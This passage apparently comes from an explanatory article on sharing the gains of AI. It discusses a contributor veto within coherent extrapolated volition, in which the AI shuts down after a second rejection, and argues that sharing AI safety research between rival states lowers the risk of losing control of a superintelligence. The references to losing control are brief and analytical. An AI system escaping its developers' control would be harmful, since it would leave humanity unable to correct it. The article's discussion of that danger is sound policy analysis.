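With coherent extrapolated volition, contributors worry that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish. A majority might, for instance, want to be free to create artificial people and hurt them. Arbital suggests giving contributors a limited veto. The AI would work out what the contributors would want, weighted by how much each had contributed, and let them approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would remove the wishes of anyone who would ignore other people's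 welfare if they had unchecked power, and ask again. A second rejection would shut the AI down. This protects contributors from a disaster without giving them a larger share, but it also gives rivals a new reason to fight, over who counts as a contributor.

### Whether sharing makes AI easier to control

None of these schemes makes an AI system do what its developers intend. In the worked game, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe remains even if both states hold back. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that without a technical solution, it wouldn't matter what the designer of a superintelligence wanted, and he compared arguing about its goals to planning a victory party before winning the battle.

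Sharing can still reduce the danger by giving developers less reason to hurry. But countries sharing the models themselves could increase the danger, because more people could then lose control of one. Sharing the money and medicines that come from AI would usually be safer.

Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has a reason to share what it learns about keeping control of a superintelligence, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of one. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A government could likewise share AI safety research without a treaty and without trusting its rival to reciprocate.
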